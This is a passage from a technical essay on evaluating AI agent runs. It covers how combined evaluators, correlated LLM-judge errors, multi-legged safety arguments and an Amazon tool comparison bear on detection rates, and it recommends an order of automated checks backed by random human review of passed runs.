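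- failing a run only if both fail it catches at most the smaller of d_1 and d_2, and at least d_1 + d_2 − 1 (or zero, if that is negative).

The same limits apply to the good runs that the combination fails by mistake. Here are the ranges for the boundary evaluator combined with each of the others:

| Partner | Rule | Bad runs failed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini judge | Either | 50–58% | 3–7% |
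| | Both | 0–8% | 0–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | Either | 70–100% | 23–27% |
| | Both | 20–50% | 0–3% |
| Native scoring | Either | 84–100% | 20–23% |
| | Both | 34–50% | 0–3% |

Adding the gpt-4.1-mini judge can't raise detection above 58%, no matter how little its errors overlap with the boundary evaluator's. Adding Sol could raise detection much more, but it would also fail about a quarter of the good runs.

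Im didn't test any combined rule, but the published counts narrow two of these ranges. The gpt-4.1-mini judge failed 95 of the 2,160 runs, and the boundary evaluator had passed at most about 37 of those. Even if all 37 were bad, the combination would catch about 54% of bad runs. Native scoring passed 17 of the runs that the judge failed, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

Native scoring also failed practically every run that the boundary evaluator failed, so a combined verdict that fails a run when either evaluator does is almost the same as native scoring alone. This overlap is expected, because the boundary evaluator gets its one fact about the task from the same gold that native scoring uses.

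False alarms add up when any one of many checks can fail a run. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good runs would together fail about 40% of them if their errors were independent, and 50% if no two checks wrongly failed the same run. Requiring at least two checks to fail is safer when a failed verdict automatically blocks a customer's request. When the verdict only sends the run to a reviewer, letting one check fail the run may be worth the extra reviewing because it catches more bad runs.

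### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs are good and two judges each pass 90% of the good runs and 30% of the bad ones. The first judge passes 540 good runs and 120 bad ones, so 18% of its passes are wrong. If the second judge errs independently of the first, both pass 486 good runs and 36 bad ones, so 7% of the joint passes are wrong. But if the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 18%, and its agreement adds no information.

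Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

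Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

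k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, no number of extra judges would bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same company.

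The judges were still more reliable when they agreed. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges disagreed. But if their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Even people often found these items ambiguous, so the exact figures may not carry over to agent runs.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides similar evidence. It examines 83 cases in which Jev, a decision model that is a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer in 82 of those cases.

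### Two arguments with the same weak point

Using different methods should reduce shared errors, and engineers of safety-critical software have studied by how much. They often support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or "legs". One leg might be a long series of failure-free tests, and the other a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this case for the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, meaning a 12% chance that the claim is false. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, but in the model the two legs together leave a doubt of 0.045, about three times as much. Adding the second leg still removes almost two-thirds of the doubt that the first leaves.

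A wrong specification can undermine both the proof and the tests. It makes the proof worthless and the test oracle more likely to be wrong.

When this link is very strong, a successful proof can slightly lower confidence in the system. In the model, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification but sometimes fails against a correct one. A successful proof therefore makes it more likely that the specification is wrong, which also casts doubt on the tests. Littlewood and Wright chose the numbers in these examples and take no position on whether the effect occurs in real assessments.

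The same weakness can affect agent evaluation. If a task's author misreads the airline's policy, the target database and the list of required actions will both be wrong. A judge that receives the author's specification will probably make the same mistake. Three matching verdicts would then rest on one person's reading of the policy. Having a second person derive the rules from the policy, without seeing the target database or action list, would make the checks more independent than adding another judge would.

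### The Amazon comparison

In *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026) tested three evaluation tools at Amazon on two agents that answer questions about supply chains by querying databases. Both agents were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first two tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. A person labelled 72 cases, 33 of which contained at least one failure. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

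| Tool | How it evaluates | Failures caught (of 33) | Good cases flagged (of 39) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals | LLM judge with the full trace | 30 | 4 | 0.81 |
| PromptFoo | LLM judge with text only | 29 | 19 | 0.39 |
| Agenta | Text comparison by fixed rules | 33 | 39 | 0 |

Agenta caught every failure by flagging every case. The two LLM-based evaluators caught almost the same number of failures, but the one without the trace raised nearly five times as many false alarms. It also caught only one of nine failures in choosing tools, compared with eight for Strands Evals, because the text alone doesn't show which tools the agent should have used.

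The researchers then generated new tests, using Strands Evals for 40 ordinary questions and PromptFoo for 90 attacks, such as attempts to extract internal information. The tests exposed 24 failures that the team hadn't known about, nine functional and 15 related to security, with no overlap between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that functional and security testing complement each other. But they point out that some of the lack of overlap is by design, since ordinary questions and attacks test different things. The lack of overlap therefore doesn't show that the two judges make independent errors.

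The 24 failures also come from fewer than 24 separate faults. Six of the nine functional failures come from a single bug, in which the agent wrote a query that the database accepted but that matched no rows, then told the user there was no data. The security count is less clear, because the paper's list of security failures adds up to 20 cases, not 15.

The comparison also shows that human labels contain errors. The reviewer originally passed nine of the 33 failures (27%) and changed those labels only after the tools flagged them. The true share missed may be higher, because any failure that both the reviewer and the tools missed is still labelled as a success. Leaving out the nine cases barely changes the tools' results, but a calibration sample with this many mistakes would give wrong error rates for every evaluator.

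### An order of checks

These figures suggest starting with cheap deterministic checks on every run. The boundary evaluator needs no model call, and 92% of its fail verdicts in Im's data were correct. Anthropic also ranks code-based grading as the fastest and most reliable method.

Zhang and colleagues disagree, arguing that a separate deterministic layer isn't worth the effort. Their evidence mostly concerns comparing free text with an expected answer, which code does badly. Hand-written patterns for faulty database queries caught 93% of one agent's errors but none of the other's, which were in the meaning of the query. A check on whether a reservation still exists avoids this problem because it has no text to interpret.

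LLM judges come next, for requests and qualities that no specification covers. They should have the full trace, and someone should measure their J before anyone relies on their pass rate. They are better suited to finding problems than to approving a release automatically. In the Amazon tests, repeated judgments of the same case all agreed only 82% of the time with Strands Evals and 92% with PromptFoo. When a judge finds a recurring fault, such as the query that matched no rows, a developer can often write a rule to catch it.

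People should review the runs on which the evaluators disagree, starting with those where a mistake would be hard to undo. This can be a lot of work. For example, the gpt-4.1-mini judge and the boundary evaluator disagreed on 22% of Im's runs.

Reviewing only the runs on which evaluators disagree misses the bad runs that they all pass. About 28% of the runs that the boundary evaluator passed were bad, and the gpt-4.1-mini judge also passed more than 90% of those bad runs. The same problem arises in medical studies that confirm the diagnosis only in people who test positive. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that measuring a test's error rates usually requires confirming who has the disease and who doesn't.

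People therefore also need to review a random sample of the passes. Suppose a check with the boundary evaluator's error rates scores 1,000 runs, and people review 50 of its fails and 50 of its passes, all chosen at random:

| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Bad runs found | Estimated bad runs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check failed the run | 235 | 50 | 46 | 216 |
| Check passed the run | 765 | 50 | 14 | 214 |

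The estimate is 430 bad runs out of 1,000, and the check caught half of them. Reviewing only the fails would have shown that the check is usually right when it fails a run, but not that it misses as many bad runs as it finds. This estimate also doesn't divide by J, so a weak check makes it less precise but not useless.

The reviewers should label the runs without seeing the automatic verdicts, and draw a new sample when the agent or the judge changes. A sample of 50 passed runs is too small to find rare breaches reliably. If 1% of passed runs contained a serious breach, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Any breach the airline can't tolerate therefore needs its own check on every run.
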